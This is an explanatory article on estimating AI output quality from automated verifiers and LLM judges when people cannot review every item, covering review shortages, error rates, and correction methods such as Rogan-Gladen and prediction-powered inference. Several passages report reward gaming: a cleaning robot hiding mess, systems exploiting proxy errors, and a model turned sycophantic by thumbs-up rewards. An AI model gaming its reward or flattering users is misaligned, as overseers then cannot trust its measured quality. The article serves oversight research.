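# Proxy Measures of AI Output Quality When Humans Cannot Review Every Item

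## The problem and the measures that stand in for review

A proxy measure of AI output quality is an easy-to-collect signal that stands in for a qualified person's judgement. Examples include the share of a coding agent's changes that fail automated tests, the share of a chatbot's answers that users mark with a thumbs-down, and the number of accepted changes that engineers later undo. Organisations rely on proxies because AI systems now produce more code, text and decisions than people have time to review. The overseen system is the AI model or agent that produces the outputs. A proxy should track the human verdict, which is the judgement a qualified person gives after reviewing an output.

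### Why people cannot review everything

The shortage of reviewers is clearest in software, because software teams record who reviewed what. Programmers propose changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before the changes are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of all pull requests that got a human review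 with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

That is one company, with uncapped AI budgets and an unusual enthusiasm for the tools, but open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, the main public code-hosting site. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by a human stayed near 80%, but by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For pull requests with traces of AI, the figure was 36%. This only suggests that reviewers paid less attention, because longer changes may draw fewer comments per line. A team that tracked only the share of pull requests reviewed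 would have missed the decline in comments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place.

AI companies have the same problem with their own code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Handing some of the reading to AI does not obviously relieve them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and found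 no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. (This is a correlation. Developers with the worst backlogs may be the ones who reach for AI review.)

Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with this shortage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed it as the problem of training an AI on a goal that is too expensive to evaluate every time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focused on ability instead of cost, defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

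The 2016 paper used the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owner cares about how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but it is easier to check whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. The research agenda already included finding such substitutes and learning when they hold. The paper warned that the substitutes track the real goal imperfectly, which makes it easier for a robot to earn reward without doing the job. It suggested basing the robot's real reward on rare but reliable evaluations. The robot should then avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because that would only break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward.

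Proxy measures mostly address the cost version of the problem, in which people could judge any given item but can't afford to review them all. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the more central case. A person could eventually understand almost any single action, but an overseer has to settle on an amount of human labour per action, and flaws too subtle to find with that much labour go undetected. Oversight can also fail when verdicts come too late to be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the cost and describes delegating the judging to a cheaper AI system as an increasingly popular remedy. It acknowledges that such judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

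### Where the signals come from

The fastest signals come from verifiers, automated checks that accept or reject an output. A test suite runs a piece of code and compares the results with expected ones. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, and a review model reads a proposed code change and comments on it. These checks can cover every item and typically return verdicts within seconds or minutes, often before anyone uses the output. Tests miss errors that nobody thought to test for, while an LLM judge misses requirements left out of its prompt and errors it isn't capable of recognising.

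Anthropic publishes one such measure, in which a Claude judge reads coding sessions and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The score would not change if a bug surfaced a month after the session.

Rework is any correction, rewriting or reversal of an output after someone has accepted it, and it provides slower evidence of quality, taking days to months to appear. In code it includes reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), follow-up fixes and, over longer periods, the rate at which AI-written lines disappear from a repository. Rework is useful evidence because somebody met a real problem and put effort into it, but it leaves out every fault that nobody noticed or bothered to fix. At the company that He and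 colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly even as human review shrank, and AI-authored changes did not bring a detectable excess of bug fixes within 14 days. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Reverts may also decline because a team that reads less of its code finds fewer problems to revert.

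Users supply a third stream through ratings, complaints, and whether they keep or rewrite the output. A thumbs-down comes within moments, while a complaint may come weeks later. Explicit ratings cover very little of the output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found that users rated about 0.6% of turns, spread over 2% of conversations. Raters also select themselves, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, cautions that these ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad interactions. Users who ask a question because they do not know the answer are also badly placed to spot a wrong one. Unedited text is ambiguous, since the user may have approved it or never read it.

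### Why a rejection rate is not a defect rate

Suppose an overseen system produces 10,000 outputs, and a complete human review would find 8,000 acceptable and 2,000 defective. A verifier checks them all, with these results:

| Human verdict | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable | 7,680 | 320 | 8,000 |
| Defective | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,480 | 1,520 | 10,000 |

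Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the verifier accepts, here 7,680 / 8,000 = 0.96. Specificity is the share of defective outputs that it rejects, here 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, or 0.56. A J of 1 means every verdict is correct, and a J of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Some authors treat "defective" as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.

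The rejection rate, the share of all outputs that the verifier rejects, is 15.2%. The true defect rate is 20%. The gap is the net result of two errors that pull in opposite directions: the verifier wrongly rejects 320 good outputs, which pushes the rate up, and lets through 800 bad ones, which pushes it down. As a formula:

rejection rate = (1 − sensitivity) × acceptable share + specificity × defective share

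= 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.152

So about 21% of the rejections (320 of 1,520) are mistakes, and the rejection rate still understates the defect rate. The rejection rate alone does not show that the verifier works, because a program that rejected 15.2% of outputs at random would have the same rate and a J of zero.

The error can also go the other way. If only 5% of the outputs were defective, this verifier would reject 6.8% of them, so the rejection rate would overstate the defect rate. The two rates match when about 9% of outputs are defective. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a judge's raw pass rate overstates the quality of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. Formulas can correct this distortion, but they need calibration, which means collecting outputs with both a proxy score and a human verdict to learn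 how one maps to the other.

The verifier in the table is better at catching bad outputs than many real ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Sensitivity was mostly above 96%, but specificity was typically below 25%. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would reject only 820 of the 10,000 outputs above. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such material, the same judge would be right about 91% of the time, while accepting everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

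### What each use demands of a proxy

How much these errors matter depends on what the overseer uses the signal for. Ranking systems can tolerate them fairly well. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier multiplies the true difference between two systems by J. With a J of 0.56, a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as 5.6, so the order stays the same but the gap is harder to distinguish from noise. This holds only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on both systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case. Language models judging search results marked far more documents as relevant than people did, but they were about equally lenient towards every search system, and the ranking held.

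That same leniency would badly distort an estimate of the quality level, such as the share of results that are truly relevant. To estimate a level, an overseer needs separate, accurate values of sensitivity and specificity for the outputs in question, not just J.

Choosing which items a person should review is a separate task, and the verifier in the table does it rather well. Reviewers who read the 1,520 rejected outputs would find 1,200 defects, compared with about 304 in a random sample of the same size. However, 800 defective outputs, or 9.4% of those accepted, would go out unread.

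Telling items apart is harder when they are close competitors. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked an LLM judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, which many teams would consider usable, but its picks captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good or bad answers. Within a single prompt the correlation was 0.27, and the judge used so few distinct scores that about two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

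The most demanding use of a proxy is as a training reward. Landesberg notes, but does not test, that training methods which reward some attempts at a prompt over others depend on those same within-prompt differences. The overseen system also changes in response to the score, so it can learn to exploit any systematic error in the proxy. The result is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. A version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeable behaviour) in check. One verifier may also not suit every purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code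 at Scale*, accept false alarms from OpenAI's training-time code checks that they try hard to avoid in its deployed code reviewer.

### Human verdicts are noisy too

The table treats the human verdict as a fact, but qualified people disagree. The usual way to express how far two raters agree is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

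Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, the verifier and the human agree on 88.8% of outputs. Given how often each accepts an output, chance alone would produce 70.9% agreement, so kappa is 0.62.

When one answer dominates, kappa can be very low even if raters usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance would have produced about 83% agreement. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 LLM judges, recommends chance-corrected measures by default because raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate by tens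 of percentage points. Collot and colleagues prefer sensitivity and specificity because kappa can fall sharply when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare class well. Their preference seems right when a trustworthy reference verdict exists, while kappa suits comparisons between two raters when neither is the reference.

Sometimes there is no single reference judgment to check a proxy against. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI answers to mental-health prompts. The reliability of a single expert's ratings of how well the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers was 0.087, where 1 is perfect. Averaging all three experts' ratings raised it only to 0.223. Their disagreement was systematic because they held different clinical views of what an AI should do, so a proxy that faithfully tracked one expert's ratings would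 be wrong by another's standards.

Even a judge with high agreement can find differences between systems that do not exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often a biased judge produces these false positives. With ratings on a short scale, for most agreement measures, the risk was highest at levels conventionally labelled "almost perfect" and returned to normal only above 0.99. An agreement coefficient summarises how much two raters differ, but even a small difference can produce a false winner if it consistently favours one system.

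## Estimating human judgement from an automated verdict

The verifier accepted 8,480 of the 10,000 outputs, or 84.8%, while a human reviewer would accept 80%. A team that has only the verifier's verdicts can't correct for this difference by collecting more of them. The 95% confidence interval around the verifier's acceptance rate already runs from 84.1% to 85.5%, and more verdicts would only narrow it around the wrong number. The team also needs some human labels. Suppose it draws 500 of the outputs at random and has people review them. Several statistical methods can combine those 500 labels with the verdicts on the other 9,500 outputs, and some make much better use of the labels than others.

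### Working back from the acceptance rate

Let θ be the share of outputs that a human reviewer would accept, q1 the verifier's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The acceptance rate p is 1 minus the rejection rate, so the earlier formula for the rejection rate becomes:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0)

For the verifier in the table, that is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.848. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into a straight line whose slope is Youden's J:

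p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

The line starts at 1 − q0 because a system with no acceptable outputs at all would still get that share past the verifier. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

With the table's numbers, (0.848 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.56 = 0.448 / 0.56 = 0.80, which is the true share.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. The estimator cannot work when J is zero, because every level of quality then produces the same acceptance rate.

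The team has to estimate q1 and q0 from its 500 labels. On average, the sample will contain 400 acceptable outputs, of which the verifier accepts 384, and 100 defective ones, of which it rejects 60. The specificity estimate is less precise because it rests on only about 100 outputs, and its standard error is 4.9 percentage points. If the sample showed a specificity of 0.65, the corrected estimate would be 81.6% instead of 80%.

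### Subtracting the average error

A shorter method uses neither error rate. Among the 500 labelled outputs, the verifier wrongly accepts about 40 and wrongly rejects about 16. Its acceptance rate is therefore too high by (40 − 16) / 500, or 4.8 points, and subtracting that from 84.8% gives 80%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method, usually shortened to PPI. They had in mind scientists with a machine-learning model that makes cheap predictions and only a few real measurements, and their version covers medians and regression coefficients as well as averages. Counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, the estimate of an average is:

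PPI estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled outputs − average of (verdict − human label) on the labelled outputs

The second term is called the rectifier. For simple averages, the formula is older than that name, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

PPI gives an unbiased estimate however bad the verifier is, because it uses the labelled sample to measure the verifier's error. This requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs the team wants to know about, and the verifier to be independent of the labels. If a team keeps adjusting its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 500 labels, then uses the same 500 to measure the judge's error, it will underestimate that error.

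Plain PPI has a weakness, though. It always applies the full correction, so a poor verifier can add more noise than information and leave the team worse off than if it had used the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this with a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = average human label + λ × (average verdict on the unlabelled outputs − average verdict on the labelled outputs)

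Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 86% of the labelled sample but 84.8% of everything else. The sample was probably a bit better than the rest, so the human acceptance rate in it is probably a bit too high, and λ determines how far to lower it. The best value is:

λ = [n / (n + m)] × covariance(verdict, label) / variance(verdict)

where m is the number of labelled outputs and n the number of unlabelled ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, the ratio of covariance to variance has a simple meaning. It is the share of accepted outputs that are really acceptable minus the share of rejected outputs that are. In the table those shares are 90.6% (7,680 of 8,480) and 21.1% (320 of 1,520), so the ratio is 0.695. Multiplying by 9,500 / 10,000 gives a λ of 0.66. The 1.2-point difference in this example would lower the human rate by 0.8 points.

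### What the verdicts are worth

All these methods would give 80% on a perfectly typical sample, but they differ in how far they stray on a real one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, put the estimators side by side. In the notation used here, with m1 and m0 for the numbers of acceptable and defective outputs among the m labelled ones, the variances are:

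Human labels alone: θ(1 − θ) / m

Rogan-Gladen: [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

PPI: p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (p − θ)²] / m

PPI++ with the best λ: [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdict and the human label, and ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

The table below applies these formulas to 500 labels and 9,500 further verdicts. It also covers the weaker judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%. Each "worth" column shows how many human labels, used alone, would give the same precision.

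| Method | Standard error, J = 0.56 (points) | Worth in labels | Standard error, J = 0.21 (points) | Worth in labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 1.8 | 500 | 1.8 | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.3 | 293 | 5.7 | 49 |
| PPI | 1.5 | 687 | 1.9 | 465 |
| PPI++ | 1.4 | 793 | 1.7 | 549 |

The 9,500 verdicts from a fairly good verifier are worth about 190 extra human labels with PPI and about 290 with PPI++. If a review takes five minutes, that saves 16 to 24 hours of reading, which is useful but far less than the number of verdicts might suggest. The 95% interval narrows from 80% ± 3.5 points with the labels alone to 80% ± 2.8 points with PPI++. Running the verifier on a million more outputs would barely help, because PPI++ could never make these 500 labels worth more than 819. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the verifier's verdicts relate to human ones, and only more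 human labels can reduce it.

The weaker judge adds the equivalent of about 50 labels under PPI++. Plain PPI does worse with this judge than without it, which is the problem λ was meant to fix.

### Why Rogan-Gladen does so badly

The Rogan-Gladen correction combines the team's 500 human labels with 9,500 automated verdicts, yet its estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone.

Part of the explanation is that the method uses the labels only to estimate the verifier's error rates and discards the most useful information in the sample, which is that people accepted about 400 of the 500 outputs. The rest comes from dividing by J, which multiplies any error in the sensitivity estimate by θ/J. The multiplier is 1.4 for the verifier with a J of 0.56, but 3.8 for the weaker judge, so a sensitivity estimate that is one point off moves the answer by almost four points. As J approaches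 zero, the multiplier grows without limit. The estimated J can even be negative by chance, and the estimated share of acceptable outputs can fall below 0% or above 100%.

J can be that close to zero for real judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured a J of 0.094 (95% interval −0.056 to 0.247) for Mistral Large when it graded another model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by that number gives a nearly meaningless result. PPI++ avoids this problem because J appears in the numerator of λ, through the covariance between verdict and label, which equals θ(1 − θ)·J. When J falls to zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the guarantee as asymptotic, meaning it holds for large samples. With a few dozen labels, λ is itself a rough estimate and adds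 some noise.

Correcting the raw acceptance rate can also make the estimate less accurate. Fiedler cites work in epidemiology from 2003 which found that a Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average error than the raw rate. In the running example, with 50 labels instead of 500, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, while the raw acceptance rate is only 4.8 points off. Using the 50 labels alone gives a standard error of 5.7 points, also worse than the raw rate, and PPI++ is slightly better at 4.4. However, a team can't know that the raw rate is only 4.8 points off without collecting labels, and that error doesn't shrink as the verifier checks more outputs.

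*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which a Rogan-Gladen estimate, given unlimited verdicts, is better than using the same labels for a direct human estimate. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least 85% accurate when half the outputs are acceptable, and at least 89% accurate when 80% are. None of the seven judges tested on human preference votes from the site Chatbot Arena met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. The paper also recommends choosing the mix of labelled outputs deliberately. In the running example, following its rule would mean labelling about 180 defective outputs among the 500 instead of 100, which lowers the standard error from 2.3 points to 2.1. That is still higher than the standard error from the labels alone, and the team would have to find the extra defective outputs first.

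The method is still used because the labelled outputs can come from a set with a different share of acceptable work than the set being evaluated, as long as the verifier's error rates are the same on both. This is possible because the method ignores the acceptance rate in the labelled sample. The guarantee of PPI and PPI++ does not hold in that situation.

### How the methods compare in general

Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking in the table holds beyond these particular numbers. When the team chooses which outputs to label at random and J is above zero, PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect verifier. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions.

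They also consider maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the data most probable, including the share of acceptable outputs in the labelled sample. This method has the same three unknowns as Rogan-Gladen, but in large samples it is exactly as precise as PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is therefore less precise because it ignores the share of acceptable outputs in the labelled sample, not because it describes a verifier by its sensitivity and specificity.

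They then ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The simulated judges had sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, and the true share of acceptable outputs ranged from 10% to 90%. The raw acceptance rate usually missed badly, and its confidence intervals often excluded the truth. With only 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased too. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. (On real votes from Chatbot Arena, they were about three times as wide.)

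The tenfold difference is due more to Rogan-Gladen's poor performance than to the value of the judge. The simulations did not include a comparison with human labels alone. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, ρ² is at most 0.04, so using PPI++ is equivalent to having at most about 4% more human labels. Nearly all of its advantage over Rogan-Gladen in that case comes from preventing a bad judge from degrading the estimate that the human labels provide.

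Other researchers have modelled the judge in more detail. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, with an extension for judges that are better on some kinds of output than on others. In *The RAT* (2026), von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues use a Bayesian model to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering. Their judge gives one verdict on whether the system found the right documents and another on whether the answer is correct. Their preliminary analyses did not support the simplest assumption, that each verdict depends only on the fact it is about, so they allowed both verdicts to depend on the whole situation, which added 18 parameters to estimate. A single sensitivity and specificity can therefore be too simple a description of a judge even when the overall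 average is right.

### A limit on the savings

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of labels can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Even with unlimited verdicts, the labels can give at most as precise an estimate as 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels used alone.

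Under this formula, the gain is large only when the correlation is high. The verifier in the running example has a correlation of 0.62 with human labels, which multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1.64. For 500 labels to give the same precision as 5,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

Their main theorem concerns judges no better than the systems they judge. It assumes that the judge agrees with the human verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system produces acceptable outputs. Then ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

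A judge that accepts every output agrees with people exactly as often as the system's outputs are acceptable. The theorem covers every judge that agrees with people no more often than that. The threshold rises as systems improve: if 95% of a system's outputs are acceptable, a judge has to agree with people more than 95% of the time to escape the limit. The judge of student-program feedback described earlier does not exceed its threshold. Its ρ² is about 0.06, so it could make 500 labels about as informative as 530.

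The limit also means that, on random samples, Rogan-Gladen cannot improve on the human labels alone if the judge meets the theorem's condition. With unlimited verdicts, its variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, so it helps only when ρ² is above one half. Under the theorem's condition, ρ² cannot exceed one half.

Dorner and colleagues give an example of how a weaker model can misjudge stronger ones. The task has yes-or-no answers, and the models being judged are right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when it is wrong. When a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model's correct answer as a mistake. The judge therefore ranks the models in the exact reverse of their true order.

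High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed, either. Suppose 95% of a system's outputs are acceptable, and a program accepts a random 95% of all outputs. It will agree with people 90.5% of the time and have an average error of zero, but its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are acceptable, so just as many human labels are needed. A judge with 85% agreement can also be biased by up to 15 percentage points, overstating or understating quality depending on which way its errors fall.

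The most important way around the theorem's limit is to use a verifier that is better at checking the work than the system is at doing it. This is plausible when checking is much easier than producing, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. If the verifier makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four, though the achievable factor can be much lower. The verifier in the running example makes 56% as many mistakes as the system it checks, so its limit is about 3.6, but its actual maximum is 1.64. In tests on two benchmarks with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

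Teams might also get around the theorem's limit by dividing outputs into groups and sampling each group separately, since the theorem assumes that every output is equally likely to get a human label. Dorner and colleagues found that even then, PPI rarely more than doubled the value of the labels when judging the strongest models. They also point out that the theorem applies to any cheap evaluator, including crowdworkers whose majority view is less accurate than the system.

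The limit applies to estimates of an overall share, not to picking out items for people to review.

### Graded scores

Many LLM judges give a grade from 1 to 5, or a probability, instead of a yes or no. A team can use the labelled sample to estimate what share of outputs people accept at each grade. This keeps the difference between a 4 and a 5, which would be lost if the team picked a cut-off and treated everything above it as accepted.

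With few labels per grade, those shares will be noisy. Suppose people accept 28 of 40 outputs graded 3 (70%) and 39 of 60 graded 4 (65%). If the judge is any good, the lower rate for grade 4 is probably due to chance. Isotonic regression, which doesn't allow a higher grade to predict a lower acceptance rate, would pool the two grades and assign both 67%. The team then replaces every output's grade with the predicted share and averages over all outputs. Finally, it adds the average difference between the human labels and the predictions in the labelled sample. This step is PPI again, and it corrects the average if the curve has the wrong shape. The team should fit the curve on one part of the labels and measure the remaining error on another, since a curve will look too accurate on the labels used to fit it.

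The shape of the curve does affect precision. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three grades and a human quality score on a continuous scale. When quality rose by the same amount from each grade to the next, all the corrected methods did equally well. When the rise to the top grade was much larger, they all remained valid, but PPI and PPI++ produced wider intervals than a flexible curve or a separate average for each grade. PPI++ can't adjust for uneven steps because it rescales all the grades by the same factor.

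Dorner and colleagues extend their factor-of-two limit on savings to PPI with graded scores, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy after calibration. When they replaced Llama 3.1 405B's chosen answers with the probabilities it assigned to each option, the savings increased, but the factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model.

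## Why a calibrated measure fails when the system changes

Suppose the team now replaces the model behind its system. The verifier checks 10,000 outputs from the new model, and the team would like to reuse the 500 human labels it collected for the old one. Every correction then depends on something having stayed the same:

- Rogan-Gladen depends on the verifier's sensitivity and specificity (0.96 and 0.60).
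- PPI depends on the verifier's average error, an excess of 4.8 percentage points.
- A calibrated score replaces each verdict with the share of outputs that people accepted at that verdict, so it depends on those shares (90.6% for accepted outputs and 21.1% for rejected ones). PPI++ with the old labels gives almost the same estimates.

A change that moves the acceptance rate usually preserves at most one of these, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

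### More good outputs, same verifier

In the mildest case, the new model produces better outputs and the verifier's error rates stay the same. If the share of acceptable outputs rises from 80% to 90%, the verifier accepts 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 90.4% of all outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives the true share, (0.904 − 0.40) / 0.56 = 90%.

PPI still subtracts the old offset of 4.8 points and reports 85.6%. That offset is now too large because there are only half as many defects to accept by mistake. Wrong acceptances fall from 800 to 400 while wrong rejections rise from 320 to 360, so the raw acceptance rate is now only 0.4 points too high. The calibrated score is even further off, at 83.9%, because it still uses the old 90.6% probability that an accepted output is good, and that probability is now 95.6%. The raw rate happens to be nearly right at this level of quality, so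 both corrections make the estimate less accurate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows the same pattern in a simulation. The true share of correct answers was 50%, while the share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, prefer calibrated scores but confirmed this weakness on chatbot preference data. A mismatch of about 20 points in the labelled set biased their own method by 14 points and Rogan-Gladen by less than one.

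### Subtler defects

Now suppose quality stays at 80%, but the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. More of its bugs pass the tests, so specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the verifier catches 800 of the 2,000 defects instead of 1,200. Its rejection rate falls from 15.2% to 11.2%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of acceptable outputs, calculated with the old error rates, is 87.1%.

That apparent seven-point improvement did not happen. The number of defective outputs that get past the verifier has risen by half, from 800 to 1,200. PPI and the calibrated score are also wrong, but by less, at 84.0% and 82.8%.

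Collecting more verdicts wouldn't expose the problem, because the team observes only the acceptance rate, which depends on three unknowns: the model's quality and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. An acceptance rate of 88.8% could mean that the model improved and the verifier didn't change. It fits equally well if quality stayed the same and specificity is 0.40, or if quality fell to 75% and specificity is about 0.33.

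Medical researchers have long known that a test's error rates depend on who takes it, which they call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that when doctors move a test from a population where a disease is common to one where it is rarer, the test typically catches a smaller share of sick people and wrongly flags a smaller share of healthy people. (Doctors call the share of sick people caught "sensitivity", which corresponds to the verifier's specificity.) One reason, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, is that the share of cases a test catches depends on how severe they are.

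If AI outputs follow this pattern, Rogan-Gladen's assumption will tend to fail when a system improves, and the errors will all overstate the system's quality. Suppose the share of acceptable outputs rises to 90%, sensitivity rises to 0.98 and specificity falls to 0.40. The verifier would accept 94.2% of outputs, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 96.8%. The team would believe that 3.2% of outputs are defective when the true figure is 10%. This argument rests on an analogy, though. Better models might instead reduce every kind of mistake in equal proportion, and the team can find out only by collecting new human labels.

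Specificity can also fall because the work itself changes. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of the defects in small bug fixes and 40% of those in large new features, and the old outputs contained 1,000 defects of each kind. Overall specificity is then 0.60. If users start asking mostly for large features, specificity will drift towards 0.40 even though neither the model nor the verifier has changed.

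The team can still use the old labels in this case by sorting them by type of task and weighting them to match the new mix. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating LLM judges, such reweighting requires that the relationship between an output's observed characteristics and its human label be unchanged, and that the old sample cover everything in the new one. If a team has no labels for large features, for example, weighting can't create them. It is also risky to infer from one failed attempt at reweighting that the underlying relationship has changed, and the study does not draw that conclusion.

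### A system that runs its own verifier

Coding agents can run the tests before they submit their work. Suppose the new version runs the team's verifier on each output and retries until one passes. If each attempt is like a fresh draw from the old system, every final output passes and 90.6% are acceptable, the same share as among the outputs that passed before.

Rogan-Gladen now gives an impossible 107%, and PPI gives 95.2%. The calibrated score gives exactly the right answer, because selecting outputs by their verdict doesn't change what the verdict means. In practice the true share would probably be lower, since tasks that fail on the first attempt tend to be harder. The rejection rate is now zero and will stay there whatever happens to quality, so the verifier's verdicts can no longer be used to track it.

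The table compares the estimates, all in percent:

| Change | True share acceptable | Acceptance rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | Calibrated score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| More good outputs | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
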